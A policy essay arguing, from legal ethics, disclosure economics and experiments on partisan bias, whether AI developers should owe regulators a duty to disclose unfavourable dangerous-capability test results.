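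Lawyers don't control what adverse law says. Cyrus was the losing lawyer in McGhee, but Alaska's Supreme Court wrote the opinion. An AI developer builds the model, chooses the tests, sets the computing budget and decides when to stop testing. Since the developer creates the risk and profits from the model, it seems fair to ask more of it than of a lawyer who found an unwelcome case. But a developer that controls the testing can also avoid producing adverse results, and a duty to disclose only known results gives it a reason not to test.

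One commenter on the Social Security rule similarly worried that claimants might avoid medical examinations for fear of having to disclose the findings. The agency called this speculative, reasoning that people act in their own interest and seek treatment when they need it. That answer is less convincing for developers, because a developer can still sell a model without testing it for weapons knowledge, whereas a patient who skips an examination may go without treatment.

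The agency's disclosure rule also leaves a gap. A representative may talk to a claimant's doctor, keep her own notes private, and decide not to ask for a written opinion. This lets her find out that the doctor is unhelpful before there is any document to disclose. A developer could do much the same by running informal trials, then carrying out the official test only if the results looked reassuring.

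### Why lawyers may keep bad facts to themselves

The most serious objection to the analogy is that test results are facts, and the adverse-authority rule covers only law. Lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, but in an ordinary case they can usually leave the other side to bring out facts that hurt their clients.

The North Carolina State Bar's *98 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (1998) describes a case close to the developer's situation. A lawyer representing a person who claimed disability benefits asked the client's physician for a letter about the disability. The physician wrote back that she did not think the client was disabled. The claim would be heard by an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes within an agency, and nobody would argue against it. The State Bar decided that the lawyer did not have to submit the letter.

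A developer with a bad test result is much more like this lawyer than like Cyrus. Both the developer and the lawyer asked an expert a question, disliked the answer and would prefer to leave it out. The legal profession has already considered a similar problem, and in North Carolina it decided in favor of silence. Someone who cites lawyers' ethics in support of disclosure therefore has to explain why developers should follow the rule on disclosing adverse law rather than the practice of staying silent about adverse facts.

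The legal profession has reasons for treating adverse law and adverse facts differently. Fortney told the ABA Journal that the duty to disclose adverse authority helps judges decide cases consistently with precedent. A judge who gets the law wrong may mislead other courts, whereas a mistake about whether one person is disabled mostly affects that person and the benefits fund. Clients would also confide less in their lawyers if lawyers had to disclose every damaging fact. Above all, courts expect the opponent to supply the missing facts. Under a comment to Rule 3.3, an advocate is ordinarily responsible for presenting one side, and the other party presents the conflicting position.

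These reasons are much weaker for developers. A regulator's mistake about a widely used model could affect millions of people, which makes it more like a bad precedent than a mistake about one benefits claim. The developer has no client whose confidence it must protect, and it usually has no opponent. The objection still holds against simply applying the adverse-authority rule to developers, because the rule's text and case law are about legal authority, so support for a duty to disclose facts has to come from another part of legal ethics.

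### Hearings with only one side

In ex parte proceedings, where the judge hears only one party, Rule 3.3(d) requires a lawyer to tell the tribunal all the material facts she knows that it needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." So a lawyer loses the freedom to withhold bad facts when there is no opponent to find them. The Alabama State Bar's *Lawyer's obligation under Rule 3.3 to disclose adverse information in administrative proceeding* (1993) quotes Hazard and Hodes, who explain that opposing lawyers normally "police each other." Without that check, a tribunal could make mistakes that it would have avoided in a contested hearing.

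The American duty covers only facts the lawyer knows, and the comment narrows it to those she "reasonably believes are necessary to an informed decision." She therefore makes the first judgment about which facts are important, though that judgment must be reasonable.

English law is stricter. Anyone who asks a court for an order without notice to the other side must give "full and frank disclosure." The Court of Appeal listed the principles of this duty in *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe and Others* (1988). The case arose from a 1983 gold robbery at Heathrow Airport. The gold's owners traced some of the proceeds to property deals that a solicitor named Relton had managed. In December 1986, they persuaded a judge, without notice to the people affected, to freeze the money from the sale of a London dockside property. Those affected included Stephen Kay, a close friend of Relton's, and a Panamanian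 company that the two men owned.

Kay had apparently spoken openly about his connection with Relton to loss adjusters, the investigators who assess insurance claims. The owners did not tell the judge this. It mattered because a man who talks freely about such a connection may not know that the money is stolen. Kay and the company asked the courts to lift the freeze.

The Court of Appeal decided that the owners had failed to disclose a material fact, although they had not meant to hide anything they thought important. Ralph Gibson, one of the three judges, wrote that the court decides what is material, not the applicant or its lawyers. A fact is material if the judge needed to know it to deal with the application. This test is very close to the importance question in Opinion 280, except that it applies to facts.

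The English duty also covers facts the applicant would have known if it had made proper inquiries. How much inquiry is proper depends on the kind of case, the likely effect of the order on the absent party, and the urgency. An applicant's failure to see that a fact was relevant counts in its favor but does not excuse the nondisclosure. The duty therefore closes two gaps in the American adverse-authority rule. Neither a sincere failure to see relevance nor the signing lawyer's ignorance in Massey would be a sufficient excuse in an English hearing without notice.

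But the duty to inquire has limits. Kay and the company also complained about information in police witness statements. The court found no evidence that the owners had known what the statements contained, and it refused to treat the owners as if they had. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to collect alarming results from its own teams but would not be liable for everything an outside body had learned and not passed on.

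The court found the omission material but left the freeze in place, because the first judge would have ordered it at once even if he had known about Kay's openness. So the court did not require but-for materiality, a stricter threshold under which a fact counts only if it would have changed the decision. It considered the likely effect on the decision only when choosing the penalty. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer could break its duty by omitting a result that would not have stopped a release, but might keep its permission to release the model. Materiality is easy to confuse with effect on the decision. Another of the judges, Balcombe, agreed that the omission was material but later called it "immaterial" because it had made no difference.

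The third judge, Slade, called the principle healthy but warned against taking it to extremes. He had noticed that people with little hope of getting an order lifted on the merits were accusing the other side of non-disclosure on weak grounds. He also thought the line between material and immaterial facts could be uncertain in large commercial cases. That line would be at least as hard to draw in a developer's test records, so a law that canceled a release for any material omission would invite competitors and campaigners to use the same tactic.

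In *Stanford International Bank Ltd, Re* (Morritt, Arden and Hughes, 2010), the Court of Appeal later said that a prosecutor who seeks an order without notice should "put on his defence hat," ask what he would tell the judge if he represented the absent party, and then tell the judge that. A safety team could likewise ask what a well-informed critic with the complete file would say about its evidence. This would probably produce better disclosure than asking the team whether it considers its own bad results important.

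People affected by an English court order made without notice can soon challenge it. Kay and the company brought and lost their first challenge within three weeks of the original order. An applicant has a strong reason to be candid, because the absent party will soon see what the judge was told and may know what is missing. The people at risk from an AI model get no such hearing, and they would not know about the missing test anyway.

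Secret hearings are a better comparison. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, who normally never learn of the requests. In December 2019, its presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, rebuked the FBI for making claims that its own information contradicted and for withholding facts "detrimental to their case." The government already owed the court a "heightened duty of candor." The omissions also led Collyer to question the reliability of other FBI requests. EPIC's *Intelligence Court Rebukes FBI* (2019) notes that the rebuke followed a report by an inspector general, an internal watchdog, so someone other than the judges uncovered the problem. A duty of candor for developers would probably need a similar inspector with access to their files.

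### Whether a regulator needs the same protection

A judge considering an urgent application may have only an afternoon and one side's papers, while a regulator may have months, technical staff and legal power to demand documents. If the duty of full disclosure exists only to protect decision-makers who can't investigate for themselves, AI developers should not owe it to a regulator with those resources.

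The American rules give this objection some support, because they vary the duty with the agency's task. When an agency decides a case, all of Rule 3.3 can apply, including the duty in Rule 3.3(d) to disclose adverse facts in a one-sided hearing. When it makes rules or policy, Rule 3.9 applies most of Rule 3.3 but leaves out that duty. Rule 3.9 does not apply to a negotiation or other two-sided dealing with an agency. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model would be fairly close to a judge deciding a case. If the regulator only files the safety reports it receives, it is not acting much like a judge, and Rule 3.3(d) gives much weaker support for a duty to disclose.

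State bars have disagreed about hearings between these extremes. In Alabama, the acting chief judge of a Social Security hearing office had a letter written to complain that well-known lawyers were teaching others, in seminars and on videotape, that they need not submit medical evidence that hurt their clients. The Alabama State Bar replied that Rule 3.3(d) applied and required the lawyers to disclose this evidence. It added that a federal court had required a patent lawyer to present adverse facts to the Patent Office, where applications are also one-sided.

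North Carolina reached the opposite conclusion five years later, in the opinion about the physician's letter. The agency builds a written record before the hearing, and the judge can investigate the claim independently. The North Carolina State Bar thought these supplied the missing "balance of presentation," so the lawyer did not have to. North Carolina's reasoning is more careful about the judge's power to investigate, which is the point that matters most for AI. Alabama's opinion is mostly about whether an agency hearing counts as a tribunal and never considers that power.

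But the Social Security Administration found its own powers insufficient. In its 2015 rule, it acknowledged that it did not always receive complete evidence from claimants or their representatives, and it required them to submit everything known to them that "relates" to the claim, whether favorable or not. Some commenters argued that this would make an informal process more adversarial. The agency replied that it needed a high level of cooperation from claimants precisely because the process was not adversarial. It added that claimants could explain why unfavorable evidence deserved little weight, which is what Messitte and Mannheimer had told lawyers to do with unfavorable cases.

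This is the best available answer to North Carolina, since it comes from an agency that had investigative powers and still found its files incomplete. It is less helpful to anyone who wants a materiality test, because the agency deliberately stopped using the word "material." Deciding what is material takes legal judgment, and the agency did not want to leave that to claimants. A regulator could likewise ask developers for everything related to a safety claim.

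A disability claimant's situation differs from an AI developer's in ways that favor keeping a materiality threshold for developers. Claimants include homeless people and people with serious mental impairments, while a frontier developer employs specialists who can make difficult judgments. One person's medical file is also much smaller than a developer's test records. And the agency did not abandon materiality altogether, since the federal law on fines still requires proof that a person knew, or should have known, both that the omitted fact was material and that leaving it out was misleading. The fines law therefore requires both halves of the Opinion 280 test, which Hazard and Hodes joined with "or."

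The agency also sends claimants standard forms about their treatment, work and daily activities. Claimants must answer fully and correct their answers if they learn more. An AI regulator could send developers similar forms about the major dangers. These would reduce what a developer has to volunteer, but they could not cover an unusual test or unexpected behavior that the regulator did not think to ask about.

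Bank regulators had stronger powers still. By 1992 they could order banks to change their conduct, remove managers, freeze assets before a final decision, and impose fines of up to $1 million a day (Baxter, 1993, *Fiduciary Issues in Federal Banking Regulation*). One regulator used these powers against Kaye Scholer, a New York law firm that had represented Lincoln, a failing savings bank, in the late 1980s. According to CNNMoney (2008), the firm had used aggressive litigation tactics in a bank examination, which is normally cooperative. Lincoln was $2.5 billion in the red when the government seized it in 1989.

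In March 1992 the regulator sought $275 million and froze the firm's assets. About a week later the firm settled for $41 million and accepted an order that governed its future work. *Nibbling on the Chancellor's Toesies* (Fisher, 1993) reproduces a clause of the order about material facts on subjects the firm had raised with a banking agency. The clause barred the firm from omitting such a fact on the ground that it was irrelevant under the firm's own theory of the law, if the firm knew that the agency might see the law differently. This is close to what Mannheimer later required of Cyrus. In both cases, disclosers cannot use their own theory to justify an omission when they know that others may reasonably disagree. Because the clause covers facts, it is a more useful model for AI developers than the adverse-authority rule itself.

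But the clause is weak precedent. The firm accepted it while its assets were frozen. *Neither Evaders nor Apologists*, a reply to a professor who criticized the legal profession's response to the case, emphasizes that the regulator never proved its allegations. The ABA's ethics committee also took a different view of lawyers' duties in Formal Opinion 93-375. According to Spahn's (2000) summary, a bank's lawyer may not lie to the examiner but does not have to disclose problems she has uncovered.

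Fisher, who chaired an ABA task force on the liability of banks' lawyers, thought the clause went too far, noting that it seemed to apply even when the firm was fighting the agency in court. He objected more broadly to the regulator's theory that banks' lawyers owe a duty to the government, which he thought would leave them unable to serve their clients. He also argued that the government could protect itself through its extensive authority over banks. His argument about government power applies to AI developers, but his argument about divided loyalty does not, because a developer has no client.

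But a regulator can remove a manager or impose a fine only after someone has identified the problem, and a demand for documents works best when the regulator knows roughly which documents exist. Fuller disclosure might not have saved Lincoln, since the regulators may have had enough information and acted too slowly. Still, the case gives little reason to think that strong powers make candor unnecessary.

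In Brink's Mat, urgency was one factor that could excuse an applicant from making further inquiries. A developer that spends months preparing a model for release has no such excuse. The regulator has longer to ask questions, but the developer, which knows where to look, also has longer to search its own records.

### Outside evaluators as opponents

Developers would have a better claim to a lawyer's freedom to present one side if outside evaluators did the work of an opposing lawyer. An opposing lawyer wants to win, chooses her own arguments, can demand evidence from the other party, and speaks directly to the judge. Evaluators can design tests that the developer didn't choose, but many need the developer's permission to get access, and they have no client who loses if they miss something.

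Government testers such as AISI are more independent, and their work comes closest to the agency's own record that North Carolina relied on. If a government team has the finished model, enough computing power and good elicitation, it can measure for itself the model's ability to attack a network. It would then do less damage if the developer omitted a result from its own version of that test. The team would still miss anything that testing the finished model cannot reveal, such as an incident inside the company.

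North Carolina's reasoning therefore supports a narrower exception than its conclusion suggests. A developer has some excuse for not disclosing results that the regulator can readily reproduce, but very little for withholding results that exist only in the developer's records. Even in the first case, the excuse depends on the regulator having run the test. In the disability case, the agency could have written to the same physician for her opinion, but only if it had thought to do so.

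## What economic models of disclosure predict

If a regulator knows that a developer has run a test, it can ask for the result, and in theory it may not need to ask. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, a company will reveal its bad results without any legal duty, because everyone will assume the worst if it stays silent. The case for a duty of candor for AI developers therefore depends partly on how far those conditions hold.

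### When silence gives the answer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller is forbidden to lie about the number but doesn't have to state it. A seller with 100 apples will say so, to get the best price. Silence therefore suggests 99 at most, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too. In what economists call unraveling, the same reasoning applies to sellers with 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking.

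Vague statements unravel in the same way. If a seller promises "at least six" apples, the buyer should expect exactly six. Likewise, if a developer reports only that its model scored "below 0.80" on a virology test, readers should not assume the score was much lower, because a developer whose model scored 0.50 would have said so.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. If unraveling always worked, regulators would have little use for the Opinion 280 test, because an omission can't mislead a regulator who already assumes that every missing result is bad.

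But the result depends on strong assumptions. The seller must be unable to lie, disclosing and checking the facts must cost nothing, and the buyer must know that the seller has the information and be suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman gave an example where the second assumption fails. A doctor could explain to a patient exactly what she has contributed to the study of ulcers, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand the explanation. A regulator without specialists would have similar trouble understanding a developer's account of its elicitation methods.

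To give the seller the strongest motive to hide things, Grossman also assumed that buyer and seller would never deal with each other again. Frontier developers expect to deal with the same regulators for years, so applying this assumption to them probably understates their candor.

Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. The seller reports the most favorable items, but the buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many items there are and assumes the missing ones are no better than the worst he has seen. Suppose a developer makes eight attempts at a dangerous task and reports only the seven that failed. A regulator who knows there were eight can guess that the eighth succeeded, while one who doesn't know sees only failures.

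Milgrom's result requires the buyer to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying cases in which the buyer can't verify how many items the seller has, but did not do so. This is an argument for making AI developers report how many tests they ran and how many attempts they made. These numbers would take up little space and make selective reporting much easier to spot.

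### When the regulator doesn't know whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation, which he used again in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. A seller who never received an estimate of an asset's value can't prove that they didn't, so a seller with a bad estimate can pretend to have none.

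Suppose 30 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and there is a test for danger that is always right. Developers publish good results and hide bad ones. The regulator knows all this, but doesn't know which of the developers who published nothing have run the test.

If developers test 80 of the 100 models, they will find 24 dangerous ones (30% of 80) and 56 safe ones. They publish only the 56 good results, so the regulator hears nothing about the other 44 models. Those 44 include the 24 with bad results and the 20 that nobody tested, six of which are also dangerous. When a developer publishes no result, the regulator's estimate of the chance that its model is dangerous therefore rises from 30% to 68% (30 of 44).

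If developers test only 30 of 100 models, they will find nine dangerous ones and publish 21 good results. The regulator hears nothing about the other 79, of which 30 are dangerous. Silence now raises the regulator's estimate that a model is dangerous only to 38%, because most silent developers have no test results to report.

If a share *d* of models is dangerous, and developers test a share *t* and disclose only good results, the chance that a silent developer's model is dangerous is *d* / (1 − *t*(1 − *d*)). When developers test everything, this equals 100%, which is Grossman's result. When they test nothing, it equals *d*, and silence is uninformative. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous and a regulator blocks any model with more than a 50% chance of being dangerous. If developers tested fewer than about 57% of models, the regulator would allow silent developers' models, including those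 with hidden bad results.

Silence is an even weaker signal when the danger is rare. If only 2% of models were dangerous and developers tested 80% of them, a developer's silence would raise the estimated chance that its model is dangerous to about 9%. That is alarming for a catastrophic risk, but a regulator would struggle to accuse a particular company of hiding something on that basis.

Concealment also harms honest developers. In the first example, 14 of the 44 silent cases are safe models that nobody tested, and the regulator has to treat them with the same suspicion as the rest. An effective duty to disclose would help these developers, because silence would then mean only that the developer had not run the test.

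A duty would therefore add more for some kinds of evidence than for others. Regulators can be fairly sure that the largest developers test for biological and cyber capabilities, since their own safety policies often require it. If one of them released a major model without reporting any biological test results, a regulator would have reason to suspect a bad result. But outsiders rarely know whether a developer has dropped a test halfway through, tried an unusual one or noticed strange behavior during internal use. Unraveling brings out little of this evidence, so a duty would be most useful here.

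### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyzed firms that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. Without a duty to disclose, a test has little downside beyond its cost, because the firm can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. A duty stops the firm from hiding bad results. It also removes some of the suspicion of untested products, which had been another reason to test. Both effects make testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms do it.

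The earlier example shows what is at stake. Suppose a duty to disclose cut the number of tested models from 80 to 30:

| | Shown to be safe | Shown to be dangerous | Unknown | Dangerous share of the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, 80 tested | 56 | 0 | 44 | 68% |
| Duty, 80 tested | 56 | 24 | 20 | 30% |
| Duty, 30 tested | 21 | 9 | 70 | 30% |

The second row is the best. Whether the third is better than the first depends on how the regulator treats models whose safety is unknown. If it allows only models that developers have shown to be safe, it keeps out all the dangerous ones with or without the duty, and the duty only reduces the number of safe models it can approve from 56 to 21. If it allows every model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, 30 dangerous models reach the public without the duty and 21 with it. So a duty to disclose known results is more valuable where developers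 can release models without first proving them safe.

Polinsky and Shavell likewise concluded that either rule could be better for society. Their case for letting firms stay silent is that firms then test more, and the additional good results help people buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. A regulator worried about catastrophes, though, has more use for the bad results. On the other hand, the firms in their analysis can't use a bad result to make the product safer. An AI developer can add safeguards or delay a release, so failing to run a test could do more harm than their analysis suggests.

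The analysis also fits AI badly because the people at risk in it are the firm's own customers, who will pay less for a product they suspect is dangerous. A customer who uses a model to write software has little reason to pay less because it might help a stranger make a weapon. The regulator therefore has to supply the pressure to disclose that comes from customers in the theory.

In one economic model of disclosure, disclosure rules make no difference if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know about the risk. This result wouldn't apply to an AI system that contributed to a pandemic, because no developer could compensate the victims.

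Less testing does not always make society worse off. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that can raise an asset's value from mere foreknowledge. A survey that finds a leaking roof allows repairs, whereas early news of a change in market prices only helps one party get a better deal. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure encourages people to gather too much information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. AI developers are sellers, so this supports a duty to disclose. But a dangerous-capability evaluation is more like the roof survey, and society has good reason to want more of these evaluations.

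*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* confirms that mandatory disclosure works best when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but finds that it can fall short when the seller knows more before investigating. AI developers usually know more before formal testing, if only from informal trials, and could skip a test they expect to go badly. A regulator can counter this by treating a missing test as a bad sign, but only if it knows the test is missing.

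A duty to disclose may also discourage developers from reporting late. A developer that finds an old alarming result in its logs may be unable to prove when it first noticed the result, and might fear that a report would look like an admission of hiding it for months. Reliable dates on test records would help, as would leniency for developers that come forward on their own.

All these effects are weaker when a developer needs the test for its own purposes. It has to know how well a model finds software flaws to sell it to security teams, and it can't choose suitable safeguards without some idea of how dangerous the model is. It also has less to gain from avoiding a test that a government body will run anyway. A developer is more likely to avoid tests that could only produce bad news, such as a search for ways around its own safeguards.

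### What a duty to test would change

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would no longer discourage testing, and requiring disclosure would be the better rule. Developers could not avoid bad news by choosing not to test. In the example, such regulation would keep testing at 80 models or raise it to 100.

In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Nor do they require tests of how long the brake cables last. Any minimum testing requirement for AI would have similar gaps. It would also have to cover elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, or a developer could comply with a few halfhearted attempts. A duty to test therefore helps most with dangers that regulators already understand,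 and much less with those they don't foresee.

### Vague duties and weak penalties

Grossman opposed broad duties to disclose "material" facts when disclosure is otherwise free. After something goes wrong, he argued, buyers can always claim that the seller withheld a material fact and search the seller's records for evidence. Sellers who expect this will disclose an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant. This over-disclosure makes the important items hard to find, so the reader learns less than before.

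Grossman accepted that a duty to disclose has advantages when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that it is cheaper for the seller to disclose the known ones than to confirm that everything else works. AI models are more like houses than boxes of apples in this respect. Grossman also urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion, because it might not hold where disclosure is costly. His argument is better read as a reason to define materiality carefully than as a reason to have no duty.

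In Dye's 2015 model, sellers must pay damages to the buyer if an investigator later discovers that they withheld information. Over a wide range of cases, raising the damages made sellers disclose less. Buyers knew they might receive compensation, so they were willing to pay more for an asset whose seller had said nothing, which made silence more profitable.

A fine paid to the government would not have this effect, but the same algebra shows how large the fine must be to deter concealment. Suppose investigators catch one concealment in ten. A fine of five times what the developer gained by hiding the result will cost it, on average, only half of that gain, so the developer still profits from hiding it. To deter concealment, the fine must be more than ten times the gain. Releasing a major model on schedule can be worth a great deal, so raising the chance of detection may be easier than imposing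 a large enough fine.

### What an opponent adds

Economists have also studied why decision-makers rely on rival advocates instead of a neutral investigator. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain this as a way to motivate effort when the decision-maker can't see how hard investigators work and can reward them only according to the final decision.

Suppose one search has a 40% chance of finding strong evidence that a model is safe, and another has a 40% chance of finding strong evidence that it is dangerous. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out, and the decision-maker knows no more than if nobody had searched. Paying a neutral investigator for an inconclusive outcome would therefore reward her even if she did nothing, so she has to be paid for a conclusive one.

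With that incentive, her first search gives her a 40% chance of being paid. Doing both raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because she is paid only if exactly one search succeeds. She therefore has little reason to do the second search, and if she finds evidence on both sides, she has a reason to hide the evidence for one side.

Now suppose two partisans are each paid if the decision goes their way. A partisan can't win without searching, and she wins if her search succeeds and her rival's fails, which happens 24% of the time. Searching therefore adds 24 percentage points to her chance of being paid, three times what the neutral investigator gained from her second search, so the decision-maker can get both searches for less money. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans also cost less than impartial agents when contracts reward the information itself as well as the decision.

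When only one partisan appears before a decision-maker, she hides whatever adverse evidence she has, and nobody looks for more. A duty of candor can correct only the first problem. Applied to AI, the duty would require a developer to hand over the alarming results it has, but would not give the developer an opponent's motive to search for others. Even a duty to make proper inquiries, like the one in English law, is unlikely to make a developer search as hard as someone paid to prove it wrong.

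Adding an opponent helps less if the opponent can't afford to search for information. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two adversaries who pay to gather public information. As one side's costs rise, it gathers less and the other side gathers more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. An outside evaluator with restricted access and a small computing budget is in the position of the high-cost side. The information in this study is public, so the imbalance arises even when nobody hides results, and candor alone would not correct it.

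The case for partisans is weaker if neutral investigators work hard for reasons other than pay. Staff at a government testing body earn a salary whatever they find, and many presumably took the job because they care about the answer. Developers' motives are also mixed, since their safety teams look for dangers that could delay the company's products. A regulator could still borrow the useful part of the adversarial system by paying outside evaluators for each serious danger they find that the developer has not reported. This would give the evaluators a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator would need to reproduce their findings before paying.

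## Experiments on how partisans judge evidence

In the economic models, a company can tell which of its results are bad. The Opinion 280 test similarly depends on the lawyer being able to predict what a reasonable judge would think important. A safety team applying the test would have to predict how a regulator would react to evidence about its employer's product. In experiments on similar predictions, people tend to favor their own side, even when the researchers assigned it to them. None of the participants were AI developers or had to decide whether to disclose anything, so we can't infer from the results how often a developer would leave out something important.

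### Predicting what a neutral judge will decide

The best-known experiments use a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist, hit by a car, asks for $100,000. The evidence is ambiguous enough to support very different awards. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes the first version, from 1993, in which 80 undergraduates and 80 law students read the same file and guessed what a judge had awarded. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed $14,527 more, on average, than those playing the driver. The gap was nearly half of the supposed award of $30,560, which was actually one litigation expert's valuation. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favor.

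*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used the same case to test whether it mattered when people learned their side. Participants who read the file first and learned their side just before negotiating showed no such bias and settled more easily. The bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading. A review of this research, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of the information. A safety team usually knows what its company hopes to claim about a model before seeing the test results, so it reads them under the conditions that produced the bias.

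Legal training does not prevent this bias. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) studied students in moot courts, which are practice appeals, at four American law schools over two years. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought that the law favored their assigned side. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports that these students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case, which gave them plenty of time to persuade themselves.

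Spamann found that the bias can appear in much less time. In his classes, 391 students worked on a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as a Supreme Court justice. He then asked them who would win. A government victory was predicted by 50% of the government's lawyers, 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and those who had known it for five days were about equally biased. Spamann points out that the 30-point gap between the two sides' lawyers could arise even if 70% of the students had no bias.

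These students were predicting how a court would apply the law, while a developer has to judge facts. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested beliefs about facts among 473 people at four international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were already more likely to believe a factual statement if it helped their side. The effects were about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies, so those studies may overstate the bias to expect elsewhere.

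But the bias was hard to remove. An hour of debate did not noticeably reduce it, although debaters knew more arguments for the other side afterward. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 made no significant difference. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts, but just as biased about the strength of their side's case.

It isn't clear that this bias makes advocates perform worse. In the moot courts, legal writing instructors gave overconfident students lower marks for advocacy, but in the debating competitions, people whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. A developer that relies on persuasive staff to present its safety case may therefore be choosing people who readily believe that case.

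### Experts and the side that hired them

Safety researchers have more in common with expert witnesses than with debaters, because both use professional methods to measure something for whoever pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how likely sex offenders were to commit further crimes. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defense. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts all attended a two-day training workshop, then met a real attorney and scored the same four files.

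The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average prosecution expert would have given a higher score than about 80% of the defense experts. Not every expert was biased, but the biased experts had used well-known tests and had a professional duty to be impartial.

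Studies of real cases also find that experts favor the side that hired them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that these studies can't explain why. Lawyers might hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie's experiment shows that experts' belief about who is paying them can be enough to make them favor that side. Both selection and payment could bias evidence at an AI developer, because the company chooses its staff and then pays them.

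The amount of bias depended partly on the test. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that bias was more evident on a measure of psychopathic traits that relies on clinical judgment than on a more standardized measure of the risk of reoffending. This is a reason to be careful with safety conclusions that depend heavily on staff impressions, such as Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas. A fixed scoring rule leaves less room for bias, though people still have to use judgment to choose the rule and the elicitation method.

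Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment is the most relevant to materiality, because participants had to pick out the most important evidence. The researchers gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of an ambiguous child abuse case and asked how credible the allegation was. Participants believed that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Who they thought had hired them did not significantly affect their credibility ratings, but it did affect which evidence they called most compelling. Those working for the defense chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

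The difference was small, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, and only just statistically significant. Each participant had also received a letter and a record of a phone call emphasizing the hiring side's view, so the one-sided briefing, rather than loyalty, may have caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that a safety team could reach a reasonable conclusion about a model and misjudge which results a regulator would want to see, a mistake that checking the conclusion would not reveal.

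People are also poor at noticing their own bias. Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with one another, but the experts still did not recognize the problem, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and recommended willpower and introspection as remedies. A safety team's signed statement that it judged its evidence impartially would therefore be weak evidence that it had.

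### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The English Court of Appeal told prosecutors to ask themselves what they would say for the absent party. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a similar exercise on 98 business students, again using the motorcycle case. After reading the file, half the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. All of them then guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and had 30 minutes to negotiate. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the outcome counted toward their grades.

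Without the list, motorcyclists guessed $21,783 more than drivers, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap fell to $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle. The list probably caused most of this change, though the instructions, as Stark and Milyavsky quote them, also told the students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Students could have corrected their guesses by roughly that amount without thinking about weaknesses, but Babcock and colleagues had found earlier that telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

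Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 law schools, who played the lawyers instead of the parties. They cut part of the instructions that they thought too suggestive, raised the sums of money by half to allow for inflation, and asked separately what settlement would be fair, whatever the judge had decided. The list removed the bias from predictions but barely changed views about fairness:

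| Experiment | Question | Gap without a list | Gap with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | What did the judge award? | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Stark and Milyavsky | What did the judge award? | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
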